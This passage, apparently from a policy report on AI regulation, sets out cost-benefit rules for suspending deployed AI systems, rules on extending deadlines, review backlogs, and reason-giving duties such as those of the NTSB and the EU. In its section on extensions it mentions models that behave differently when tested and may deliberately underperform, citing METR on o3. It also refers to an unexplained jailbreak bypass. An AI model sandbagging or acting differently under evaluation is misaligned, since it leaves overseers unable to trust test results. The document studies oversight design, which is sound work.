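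Suppose H is $50 million and C is $5 million. The restriction is worth it if p is more than 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. An official who thinks there is a 15% chance of danger should suspend the system, even though it is probably safe, because each day of suspension prevents an expected $7.5 million of harm and costs $5 million.

The word "while" matters because p changes as reviewers learn more. Suppose they run a test that would expose the fault 80% of the time if it existed, and the test finds nothing. The chance of danger falls from 15% to about 3%, well below 10%, so they should lift the restriction that day. If they leave it for another two weeks because nobody has scheduled a decision, customers lose $70 million for very little added safety.

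The rule also shows why narrow restrictions are useful. Suppose that switching off one feature prevents 95% of the harm and costs $500,000 a day. It is worth doing if p is more than about 1%. If p is 8%, the full suspension would cost more than it saves, so an official who considers only that option would wrongly do nothing. Switching off the feature would save about $3.3 million a day on balance.

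The July FRONTIER Act uses similar reasoning for independent assessors, who would judge a company's precautions by weighing the probability and size of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risk. The Act's emergency section doesn't mention benefits. A 45-day suspension at $5 million a day costs $225 million. For a danger that just reaches the bill's $1 billion threshold, the order is worth that cost only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 22.5 percentage points. For a disaster ten times as large, the cut would need to be more than 2.25 points.

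### Where the rule fails

The most serious problem with the rule is irreversible harm. The rule assumes a steady daily amount of harm, which suits dosing errors fairly well. But a model that helps someone build a biological weapon might do no damage for months and then contribute to thousands of deaths. An average of $50 million a day hides that possibility, and few people would accept a small chance of mass death just because the average looked tolerable. Because officials can lift a mistaken suspension but can't undo a death, it makes sense to act on such dangers at a much lower probability than the rule suggests.

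An irreversible action can also make a later restriction useless. If a developer has already published a model's weights, suspending its own service prevents little harm. H should therefore include only the harm that the restriction would prevent.

The Fable 5 dispute was mostly about how much harm a suspension would prevent. Anthropic didn't deny that the bypass existed, so the probability of a fault was close to 100%. But if other public models gave attackers the same help, suspending Fable 5 prevented almost nothing and couldn't have been justified at any probability. If the bypass was the first step towards the full abilities of Mythos, the harm could have been enormous. Confirming the jailbreak was therefore not enough to decide whether to act.

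Sometimes reviewers can only say that the probability p lies somewhere between 2% and 30%, and the rule supports suspending the system at 30% but leaving it alone at 2%. They can still work out the threshold for each action first. In the example, the threshold for switching off one feature is about 1%, which is below the whole range, so they can do that at once and debate the full suspension later.

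They can then look for the evidence that would change the estimate most. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. On the first evening, an official could have asked whether anyone other than the researchers had used the bypass since 9 June. If nobody had, a short delay would have looked much safer.

The developer knows most about the losses a suspension would cause, but has a strong reason to exaggerate them. Officials may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame them for a disaster but probably not for the lost work of customers they never meet. If the official writes down p, H and C when signing the order, someone else can check them against the facts a week later, without relying on the memories of people who will believe they were right.

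The cost of a suspension also changes over time. A hospital can calculate doses by hand for two days, but after two weeks tired staff may make more mistakes than the software did. A single total in dollars also hides who is harmed. If the suspended system also schedules emergency surgery, some patients could die because of the suspension, and the total would let savings for one group cancel out deaths in another. The official should therefore ask the hospitals what they would do without the system before deciding how long to suspend it, and should recalculate C at every review.

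## Extending time limits and handling backlogs

A time limit can be extended in three ways. The developer can ask for more time to answer, the reviewer can take more time to decide, or the count of days can pause while someone gets missing information. Each is sometimes fair, but without a cap, any of them can turn a 30-day review into one that lasts half a year.

A developer whose model is still on sale usually gains from delay, and so does a reviewer with too many cases. The people the system might hurt seldom have a say in whether a time limit is extended.

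### Extensions on request

Article 13 of the regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026 sets out how a developer of a general-purpose model can ask for more time. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

In the European Commission's text, the developer has to ask for more time before the limit expires and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the developer has backed up its reasons well enough and whether the extra time could harm the investigation, and it may still refuse.

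Suppose the Commission gives a developer 15 days to hand over six months of safety logs, and the developer needs longer. A good extension request would attach the four months of logs that are ready, explain that staff must remove patients' names from the rest, and promise one more month of logs on each of the next two Fridays. This is better than only citing the volume of data, because the Commission could start reading and extend the limit only for the missing logs.

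Article 13 doesn't limit the length or number of extensions a developer can have, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A developer that asks for an extension on the last afternoon may not know until the next day whether it is already late. The Commission could fix this by promising an answer within two working days and stating that the original limit applies until then.

The test also covers harm to the investigation but doesn't mention harm to the public. The Commission must consider "all the interests concerned" when it first sets a time limit, and an extension is arguably a new time limit, so officials can probably take users into account. They should do so because a ten-day extension does very little harm when the request is for a document about training data, but could matter a lot when the question is whether the model still gives these instructions.

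Article 13 covers only the limits that the Commission sets itself. A developer can't use it to postpone a serious incident report, because the AI Act fixes those deadlines. Once a company's outside lawyers and experts get access to the Commission's file, they have a week to ask for versions of documents that their client can read, and Article 13 doesn't seem to cover that limit either. A week is very short for a file that could include technical evidence from several companies.

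Other courts and authorities are more forgiving about late requests. According to D Young & Co's *UPC time limits*, the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for a group of EU countries, can extend a time limit after it has expired and sets no deadline for asking, although its judges often refuse. This helps a party whose only lawyer was in hospital on the last day, but nobody can be sure that a missed deadline is final. The Commission has a little of the same flexibility, because it can consider a late answer to its preliminary findings but doesn't have to.

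Developers can also gain time by sending a faulty file. If a file won't open, contains a virus or has a signature that the Commission can't verify, the Commission treats it as not received. It must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable period to fix the problem. Most such mistakes will be honest, but a company that sends a broken file at 11 p.m. on the last day could gain several days without giving a reason. A fixed period of one working day for resending would remove the temptation to do this deliberately.

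### The draft for AI systems

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a parallel draft for the AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own model. The draft implements Articles 75c and 75d, which the 2026 amendment added to the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Comments closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

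The European Union's amendment gave the Commission five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine and left it to decide what would interrupt that period. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten.

So the Commission could give itself more time by taking one of those steps, as it already can with models, where a request for information is enough. An official who sends a letter in the fourth year gains up to five more years. This seems acceptable for fines, since a company shouldn't escape one because its case was complicated. But it would be a bad pattern for safety decisions, because an official could always restart the time limit by asking another question.

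In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support the rules on fines and access to the file. They also ask for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information and for "equal procedural treatment regarding time limits".

The July regulation can treat parties unequally when they need more time. The Commission can set a deadline for anyone whose documents are in its file to explain which parts are business secrets, and may treat the documents as not confidential if they miss it. But Article 13 gives only the developer under investigation a way to ask for an extension. A small company that has complained about its AI supplier could therefore have to explain which parts of its documents are secret within a week or two, while the supplier, with far more lawyers,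 can ask for more time. A one-sentence amendment letting anyone with a deadline ask for an extension would solve this.

### Extensions that reviewers grant themselves

Many laws also let an authority extend its own deadline. The EU's law on public access to documents gives an institution 15 working days to answer a request. In exceptional cases it can take another 15, if it tells the applicant in advance and gives detailed reasons. Two letters show how differently officials can apply this rule.

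On 13 February 2024, six days before its answer was due, the European Commission (2024) told an applicant that it would answer by 11 March instead. It explained that some of the documents came from other organisations, which it had consulted.

The other letter, in *Nitrates Derogation Decision for Ireland* (2026), an exchange on a public website for such requests, extended the deadline for an answer due on 9 February 2026 by the same 15 days. It contained the same standard sentence about not having gathered "all the elements necessary" but didn't explain what was missing. That sentence would fit any request, and if officials can extend a case just by including it, the real limit is 30 working days.

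The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also limits how long a company can extend the deadline for answering someone's request for their personal data. The company has to tell the person about the extension, and the reasons for it, before the original deadline. The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, allows a fixed number of extra working days for "unusual circumstances", such as having to consult another agency. If the agency still can't finish in time, it has to offer the requester a chance to narrow the request or agree on another date. This would work well for AI cases, where an authority that can't finish reviewing a whole hospital assistant in time could agree to review its dosing advice first.

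### The case for an open-ended right

Uuk (2026) wants regulators to have much more freedom than this. His April *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* recommends that the Commission be able to extend its evaluation of a general-purpose model "at any stage" if a thorough assessment requires it. It also recommends longer evaluations for the most advanced models, and whenever the Commission's independent experts ask for them.

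Uuk's main argument is that outside evaluators widely agree that a test can only be as thorough as their time with the model allows. Newer models may behave differently when they detect a test, so evaluators need more time to design methods that account for this. Uuk cites the testing organisation METR, which warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model could have missed deliberate underperformance. An evaluator who begins to suspect on day 28 of a 30-day test that the model is hiding something should be able to keep testing after the deadline.

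The final regulation sets no length for evaluations, so in practice the Commission can extend them at any stage for as long as necessary. This amounts to having no limit, so the developer can't plan, the person who reported the danger may never hear the result, and an official who wants to avoid a difficult decision can always justify waiting.

EU competition law offers a compromise by letting national authorities extend their deadlines when an investigation grows or becomes more complicated, according to Mondaq's *EU court confirms that national competition authorities have flexibility*. The EU's top court sets no general maximum for the length of an investigation. But the authority must extend the deadline before it expires and give a new end date and adequate reasons, and a court can review the decision. An AI evaluator who has a suspicion on day 28 could meet these requirements by writing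 one paragraph.

For an urgent danger, though, there should be a maximum as well. Competition cases mostly concern money, which a court can award later. In an AI case the authority could allow more than one extension, but a more senior official should approve each new one and decide again whether the system should stay restricted in the meantime.

### Pauses for missing information

A pause stops the count until someone supplies what the reviewer needs. This is fair to the reviewer, who can't assess logs the developer hasn't sent, but it is easy to abuse. A reviewer who is running late can ask a minor question on day 29 and gain as many days as the answer takes. A developer can answer slowly if its product stays on sale during the pause.

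The Freedom of Information Act limits the first kind of abuse by allowing an agency to pause the clock only once to ask the requester for information, though it can pause again for questions about fees. An AI authority could adopt the same rule, which would encourage reviewers to read the whole file early and ask for everything at once. If an answer raised a new question, the reviewer could apply for an extension and explain why it was needed.

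When the developer is slow to answer, the pause should stop the reviewer's deadline but leave any temporary restriction on the system in place. In the hospital example, if the authority asks for the dosing logs and the developer takes three weeks to send them, the dosing feature stays off for those three weeks, which gives the developer a good reason to hurry. If the hospital holds the missing records and is slow to send them, the authority should consider a narrower restriction, since the developer can't do anything about the delay.

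Pauses also distort statistics on review times. If a 30-day review is paused for 20 days, the authority can report that it finished on time, even though the result took 50 days. Authorities should record review times both with and without pauses. A large difference would suggest that reviewers are asking for information too late or that developers are answering too slowly.

### What a backlog does to a time limit

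Extensions and pauses are meant for individual cases. If an office receives more cases than it can handle, nearly every case needs an extension, and longer limits only hide the problem temporarily.

In July 2026 the European Commission extended its approvals of 21 pesticide ingredients by 3 to 42 months so that assessors could finish their renewal reviews before the approvals ran out (ChemRadar, 2026). It set each new date based on how far the assessment had got. Otherwise, approvals would have lapsed for products that might be safe. But products containing these ingredients can stay on sale during the extension. Most AI models stay in use for less than 42 months, so a review of an AI model that ran this late would probably end after the developer had replaced the model.

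Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose one team finishes 10 reviews a week on average when it has enough work, and takes cases one at a time in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random, and the reviews vary a lot in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones. (In mathematical terms, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution.) Then the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is:

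**Weeks to complete = 1 ÷ (reviews per week − arrivals per week)**

The chance that a case takes longer than *t* weeks is e^(−*dt*), where *d* is the difference between reviews and arrivals per week.

| Arrivals per week | Average time to completion | Cases taking over 1 week | Cases taking over 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 days | 13.5% | 2% |
| 9 | 7 days | 37% | 13.5% |
| 9.5 | 14 days | 61% | 37% |
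| More than 10 | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually |

With 8 arrivals a week, the team is busy 80% of the time. It needs the other 20%, even if a budget officer might see it as room for savings, because cases don't arrive evenly and spare time on a quiet Monday can't be saved for a crowded Thursday. One more case a week doubles the average time, and another half a case doubles it again.

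Suppose the office receives 9 cases a week and misses its one-week limit in 37% of them. Doubling the limit to two weeks would reduce missed deadlines to 13.5% of cases, but no case would finish sooner. Hiring enough staff to raise capacity by 10%, to 11 reviews a week, would achieve the same 13.5% under the original limit and cut the average time to finish a case from 7 days to 3.5.

Extensions also take work, because someone has to read the request, check the reasons and write to everyone involved. If this took as much effort each week as half a review, the team with 9 arrivals could finish only 9.5 reviews, and the average time would double to 14 days. A busy office should therefore keep its extension notices very short.

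A sudden burst of reports is harder to absorb than a steady load. The team with 8 arrivals a week has capacity for two more reviews, so if a widely reported failure brings in 30 extra cases, clearing them takes about 15 weeks. A standard 15-day extension would be far too short, and the office would do better to borrow staff. Before doing so, it should check for duplicates. If 25 of the 30 reports describe the same fault, one review could answer all 25.

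The real figures for any office will differ. Reports about AI tend to come in clusters, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. Queues are shorter when reviews are more alike in length. If every review took the same time, the average wait before a review starts would halve. This is another reason to settle a small question first, such as whether to restrict one feature, and leave the long investigation to a separate team.

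### Putting urgent cases first

An office can also review urgent cases first. With 8 arrivals a week and no priorities, cases wait an average of 2.8 days before review starts. The table shows what happens if urgent cases go to the front of the queue but don't interrupt a review already under way.

| Cases rated urgent, out of 8 a week | Average wait of urgent cases | Average wait of other cases |
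|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 days | 3.1 days |
| 6 | 1.4 days | 7 days |

Rating one case a week as urgent is worthwhile, because that case starts more than two days sooner and the others are each delayed by only a few hours. If staff rate six cases as urgent, a truly urgent one waits more than twice as long as it would if it were the only one, because it queues behind others with the same label, and an ordinary case waits a week. The average wait across all eight cases is still 2.8 days, since a priority rule doesn't add any staff.

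There is constant pressure to rate cases as urgent. Reporters learn that calling a case urgent gets attention, and a first responder who is unsure has good reason to choose the higher rating. The office shouldn't discourage this by punishing honest mistakes. It could have a senior reviewer check each urgent case within a few hours and lower its rating if necessary, or decide in advance roughly how many urgent cases the team can handle each week. If the number stays above that, the office needs more reviewers or a stricter definition of "urgent".

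The team should interrupt its current review for the most dangerous cases. With one urgent case a week, this cuts the average wait from about 15 hours to about two. These figures count hours around the clock, so they apply only if someone is on duty at night and at weekends.

### Rules for a sound extension

The first extension should be no longer than the original limit, and much shorter if the case involves a risk to life. This cap allows extra time for difficult cases, but an official who wants to exceed it has to persuade someone more senior.

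The reasons for an extension should be facts about the case, such as a missing log or a new group of victims. Offices will want to use "high workload" most often. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a court can give an agency more time in exceptional circumstances, but a predictable workload doesn't count unless the agency is making reasonable progress with its backlog. A similar rule seems about right for AI reviews. Refusing every extension for workload would push staff to close cases carelessly just before the deadline, as may have happened with American drug approvals. An authority should be able to cite workload during a burst of reports if it also says when it expects to catch up.

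Notice should reach the developer and the person who reported the problem before the old limit expires, so that nobody learns of the extension by hearing nothing. The decision should also go on record. For the hospital's dosing assistant, the entry might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original limit | Day 30 |
| Date of the extension | Day 24 |
| Reason | The developer has sent logs from one ward out of four; the rest will arrive by day 33 |
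| New limit | Day 40 |
| In the meantime | The dosing feature stays off for children |
| Approved by | The head of a different review team |
| Told on day 24 | The developer, the hospital and the pharmacist |

An official could fill this in within ten minutes. The entry on what happens in the meantime matters most to patients, and it is also the entry a standard letter is most likely to omit. After a year, the office could count its entries by reason. If half give late logs as the reason, the office should ask for logs on day 1. If half give workload, it can use the entries as evidence for a larger budget.

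## Giving reasons for the outcome

An authority can meet a deadline without explaining its decision. Suppose the pharmacist reports the assistant to an authority that has to reply within 30 days. On day 29 an official writes that the authority has considered her report and sees no need for further action. Neither she nor a hospital deciding whether to keep using the assistant can tell from this reply whether anyone tested it.

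A duty to give reasons makes that reply inadequate. The official has to state what someone checked and what they found, which is hard to do if nobody checked anything. Other people can then compare the explanation with what they know and dispute it. The duty doesn't guarantee a good decision, since an official can invent a respectable reason for a choice made on other grounds, but a false written reason is easier to challenge than no reason.

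Two American laws require a government department to respond to recommendations for changes by a deadline and give reasons. Under each law, the recommendations come from a body of safety experts that can't order the changes itself.

### Accident investigators and the Department of Transportation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It sends its recommendations to whoever can best fix the problem, most often the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the Department of Transportation.

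The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it, or none of it. It must also give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the answer in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any date in the timetable that the department has missed.

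The NTSB asks for replies to urgent recommendations within 30 days. According to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a recommendation keeps the status "Open—Await Response" until a reply contains enough information to judge what the recipient has done or plans to do. An AI authority could easily copy this rule, so that the response time would keep running until it received a reply with that information.

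Specific answers are also easier to check. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes a recommendation that the FAA warn its inspectors about the dangers when an airline goes through a merger, a bankruptcy or another upheaval. The FAA replied that it had told all its staff about the accident in a daily broadcast. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast came before the recommendation and didn't stress the relevant guidance. In another case, the Coast Guard cited its updated policies on testing civilian staff after accidents. The NTSB read them and found they covered drugs but not alcohol.

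Written refusals can also show what a dispute is about. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues searched the letters about recommendations where the NTSB had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. At least 29 of these files mentioned cost-benefit analysis, and 90 contained the word "cost". The FAA has to weigh the cost of a major new rule, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would save lives. Someone who lost a relative in a crash may find the FAA's argument offensive, but Congress can read it and change the law if it disagrees.

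### How often the NTSB succeeds

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations because the recipient had done enough and 12 because it hadn't. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives 67 and 9 for the same year, presumably because it counts differently. By either count, about nine in ten of these closures were successes. That overstates how often recipients comply, because the board can leave a recommendation open for years after a refusal. At the end of 2025, another 197 recommendations to transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable.

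It is more informative to follow one group of recommendations from the start. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, examined all 187 that the NTSB issued on aviation from 2015 to 2019. This was their status on 31 January 2025:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable action | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, unacceptable action | 29 | 16% |
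| Closed for other reasons | 9 | 5% |
| Open, acceptable response so far | 55 | 29% |
| Open, unacceptable response | 14 | 7% |

Half of the closed recommendations took more than 1,463 days, or about four years, to close. The true median is higher, because this figure leaves out the 69 recommendations that had already been open for more than five years. An older analysis by News21, a student journalism project, found that the average time to implement a recommendation had already risen from 3.4 to 5.4 years.

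So the 90-day rule makes recipients answer early, but it doesn't make them fix the problem early. New aviation rules take years to write, and an AI developer can often change a model much faster, so the NTSB's closure times are probably a poor guide to how long AI fixes should take. Recipients can also act quickly when the danger is obvious. After an urgent recommendation about passenger harnesses that people couldn't release quickly, the FAA banned the flights concerned within three days.

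Publishing reasons doesn't settle a persistent disagreement. Since 2016 the NTSB has asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter and other for-hire flights. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that led the board to repeat the request. In July 2026, six months after making 50 recommendations about the collision that killed 67 people near Washington, the NTSB complained that many of the safety gaps were no closer to a solution.

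### The nuclear safety board and the Secretary of Energy

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out the procedure in more detail than the transport law does:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
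2. The board publishes the final recommendation and invites public comments for 30 days.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and describes what the department will do. The board can allow up to 45 more days.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board repeats or revises the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish it with the reasoning and send both to committees of Congress.
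5. For the parts that the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan. It can take 45 more if it explains the delay to the board and Congress.
6. The department must finish the work within a year or tell Congress why it hasn't and when it will.

If the danger is imminent or severe, the President decides instead and must promptly give Congress the reasons.

The fourth step is the most worth copying for AI. Under the transport law, the department can refuse a recommendation once and has no duty to answer the board's criticism of its reasons. Here the Secretary has to respond to the board's rebuttal, and so at least has to defend weak reasons a second time. One flaw is that the board has no deadline for its rebuttal.

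If the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once and nobody needs extra time, the steps from publication to finished work add up to 500 days. Recent cases have taken far longer, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The board closed a February 2019 recommendation about the Pantex weapons plant in January 2025, almost six years later. The department had finished the work a year earlier, and the remaining year was spent checking whether it was effective.

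A February 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements was still open in the Department of Energy's latest report. The Secretary had rejected at least part of it, and the department gave its final decision and reasoning about 20 months after it was made (Department of Energy, 2021). Some of the remaining work is on hold because the department has paused writing and revising its standards in order to address executive orders.

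The procedure has since nearly broken down. The board should have five members but has only one, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had met none of the commitments then due on open recommendations. The board also accused the department of blocking access to records, meetings and staff. The department had not replied when the Exchange Monitor covered the dispute in *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

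A board without a quorum may be unable to write the rebuttal that makes the fourth step useful. Anyone who adapts this model for AI should therefore name a substitute in advance, such as a parliamentary committee or an auditor, to take over the board's role if it has too few members.

### Reasons and evidence in the EU

The EU has a general duty to give reasons rather than a special procedure. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including the Commission's decisions, to state the reasons on which they are based. The Charter of Fundamental Rights treats this duty as part of the right to good administration. A company that receives a decision can use the reasons to judge whether to challenge it, and a court can use them to review it.

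It is hard to dispute reasons without seeing the evidence behind them. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation on general-purpose models, the developer has no right to see the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It can then ask for access, which comes in two levels.

| Who gets access | What they can see | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Every document that the preliminary findings mention | The Commission blacks out business secrets and other confidential information |
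| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer | The other documents too, with nothing blacked out | They can't share what they read with the developer |

The outside advisers must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities, so a developer might never read the panel's internal discussion of its model.

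Including technical experts was a good decision, because a lawyer can rarely tell whether a test of a model was sound. But the developer's own engineers know the model best, and they see only the redacted version. This is unavoidable if a competitor supplied the evidence, but if the Commission's own testers produced it, the Commission could usually let the engineers read nearly all of it.

Article 9 limits how much companies can hide. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to briefly describe each blacked-out passage. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then reject the claim in a reasoned decision, but it has to wait at least another week before disclosing the information. A company can still cause some delay by marking every page confidential, but the marking alone doesn't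 keep the pages secret.

Article 8 gives these rights only to the developer under investigation. The pharmacist would have no access to the file, even if her report had started the case.

### Explaining a decision not to act

EU law normally requires an authority to give reasons when it restricts a system. The rules on explaining a decision not to restrict one are much less consistent.

| Decision not to act | Does an AI rule require reasons? |
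|---|---|
| The AI Office declines a national authority's request to look into a system | Yes, within four months |
| The Commission closes formal proceedings against a model's developer | Yes. It must adopt a decision, and the treaty requires reasons for that |
| The Commission never opens proceedings after a complaint from a company that builds on the model | No |
| The Commission takes no action on an alert from its scientific panel | No |
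| A national authority takes no action on a complaint from the public | Not in the AI Act, though national law may require a reply |
| California's or New York's office takes no action on a report | No |
| A developer closes an outsider's report | No |

If the Commission opened proceedings because of a complaint from a company that builds on the model, it must also hear that company before closing them. This right is valuable, but it applies only once proceedings are open. The Commission can avoid it by not opening them, and then it doesn't have to explain anything.

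These gaps make inaction easier for a busy official, who has to write several pages to restrict a system but nothing to ignore a warning. The scientific panel's alerts would be the best place to start. The panel's experts already have to give reasons for an alert, so it would be reasonable to require the Commission to choose one of the transport law's three answers and publish it.

Writing a full statement of reasons for every public complaint would take too much work. A sentence or two would be enough for most, such as "We could not reproduce this error in 50 attempts on the current version." Authorities could save longer explanations for reports of an injury or a failed safeguard.

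### A closed list of outcomes

A reviewer can also avoid giving an answer by inventing a vague status, such as "under continued consideration". De Mooy's proposal for government reviews of new models would prevent this by permitting only five outcomes and requiring a written rationale for each, tied to published standards. Reviewers would therefore have to explain a release as well as a restriction.

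Under her proposal, the developer would also learn what evidence and standard the reviewers used, what it could do to get a restriction lifted, and how to appeal to a different authority. The government could black out details for national security, but only narrowly. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how they ended.

The NTSB has for years used a fixed list of statuses for its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* defines 15, ten of them for closed recommendations. One covers recipients that never replied. Another, "Reconsidered", applies when the recipient's reasons for refusing persuade the board that it was wrong, or when the recipient had already complied. Roggow found this status on only four of 187 recommendations, mostly where the recipient had already acted. A list is still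 better with a status for the reviewer's own mistakes, even if it is rarely used.

One weak point in De Mooy's list is the option of a "bounded delay pending additional evidence". Each delay has an end date, but the list doesn't prevent repeated delays. A cap of one or two would help.

She also designed the list for models that customers don't have yet. A review of a deployed system needs other outcomes, and should separate "no fault found" from "could not reproduce the fault". The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system when an error appears once in 200 attempts. Some cases won't fit any list, so a procedure could allow "other" with a senior official's signature, and add a new category when "other" becomes common.

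### Two replies to the pharmacist

Suppose the authority closes the pharmacist's case without withdrawing the assistant. A weak statement of reasons might read:

> The authority has carefully reviewed the available information and has concluded that no further measures are necessary at this time. Patient safety remains our highest priority.

This could apply to any product and any complaint. An adequate statement is longer, but an official who had done the work could write it in half an hour:

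> We have decided not to order the assistant's withdrawal. Our testers gave version 4.1 the pharmacist's question 400 times, and it read pounds as kilograms 46 times. Version 4.2 prompts the nurse to confirm the unit, and it made no such error in 3,000 attempts. We tested typed weights but not scanned notes. Eleven hospitals still use version 4.1, and their dosing feature stays off until they update. We considered a full withdrawal, but hospitals also rely on the assistant's warnings about drug interactions, where we found no fault. We will reopen the case if anyone reports a unit error in version 4.2. Until 30 June, you can ask our review panel to reconsider this decision.

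The pharmacist can now disagree with something specific. If her ward scans handwritten charts, she knows the testers missed her situation and can tell them before 30 June. A hospital statistician can work out that, with no errors in 3,000 attempts, the true error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If hospitals use the feature 5,000 times a day, there could still be up to five wrong doses a day, so the statistician might ask for more tests.

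The authority also says in the statement what it didn't test. Officials may be reluctant to disclose this because it invites criticism, but it is the most useful information in the statement for anyone whose hospital scans its notes.

### Secrets and attackers

The main objection to giving reasons is that they can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. This hardly matters for the dosing error, where the authority only has to leave out patients' names and perhaps some details of the software. It matters much more for a jailbreak, because one sentence explaining why a safeguard fails may be enough to help an attacker get past it.

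The usual approach is to split the statement of reasons into a public summary and a confidential annex. The summary gives the decision, the kind of danger and the conditions for changing the decision, while the annex contains the exact prompts and test results. De Mooy argues that secrecy should protect specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She points out that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

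By this test, officials could have told the public in June 2026, without describing the bypass, whether other companies' models gave attackers the same help as Anthropic's. Instead the government has become more secretive. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told its AI testing centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

If the statement is split into a public summary and a secret annex that is supposed to justify it, the summary can be so general that it is no better than the weak reply. Outsiders can't check whether the annex supports the summary, so somebody independent has to read both. Under the nuclear safety law, classified information is exempt from publication, but the Secretary's reasoning still goes to Congress. If the Secretary denies the board's written request for information because someone lacks clearance or doesn't need the information, the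 Secretary must notify the board in writing and give the reason in a twice-yearly report to Congress.

An annex is also of limited use to a developer if only the developer's outside advisers can read it. If the annex describes a test in which a safeguard failed, the lawyers may not realise that the testers used an outdated version, which an engineer would quickly notice. The authority could show the test to two or three named engineers who agree not to use it for anything else.

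Attackers can learn something even from a careful summary. If an authority announces that it has restricted a model because of a working bypass, people who had given up looking for one may start again. An authority can reduce this risk by publishing the decision at once and the reasons after the developer has repaired the fault. But developers may never fully repair some jailbreaks, so the reasons might never be published. It would be better to set a date, perhaps six months later, when an official who didn't make the original decision must either publish the reasons or write down why they still have to stay secret.

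## Making response times enforceable

An AI developer can miss many safety deadlines without penalty, because nobody outside can prove the delay or nobody has the right to act on it. A time limit needs five things before it really binds:

- a named company, office or person who has to meet it;
- a starting date that someone else can prove;
- a consequence for lateness;
- someone entitled to complain;
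- a record that other people can see.

Suppose the hospital software developer promised to answer reports within three business days, and the pharmacist gets her answer after twenty. The company is clearly responsible for the promise, and she can prove when the three days began because she kept her email. But she can't have the company penalised or complain to anyone about the delay, and other hospitals will never hear of it.

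| Rule | Who must act | Provable start | Consequence | Right to complain | Visible record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | Partly: "aware" has no definition, but information requests carry a deadline | Fines | Anyone, about AI systems; few people, about models | No |
| Code of Practice | Signatories only | Partly, as above | Indirect, through fines under the Act | No separate right | No |
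| SB 53 | Yes | Partly: "discovers" has no definition | Penalties, for large developers | Public can report but can't sue | Anonymised summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Mostly | Penalties, for large developers | Public can report but can't sue | Anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Companies' own promises | The company, seldom a person | Sometimes | Bad publicity, or a state lawsuit if the promise is in the company's legal framework | No | Only the promise itself |

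New York has the best rule for when the time limit starts. Its 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident happened, or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that it did. An official can ask when the engineers had those facts, regardless of what a committee later concluded. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define "discover" in California's law for themselves, which lets each company decide when its own time limit starts.

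The Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Meta has not signed, so it is subject only to the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which sets no deadline in days.

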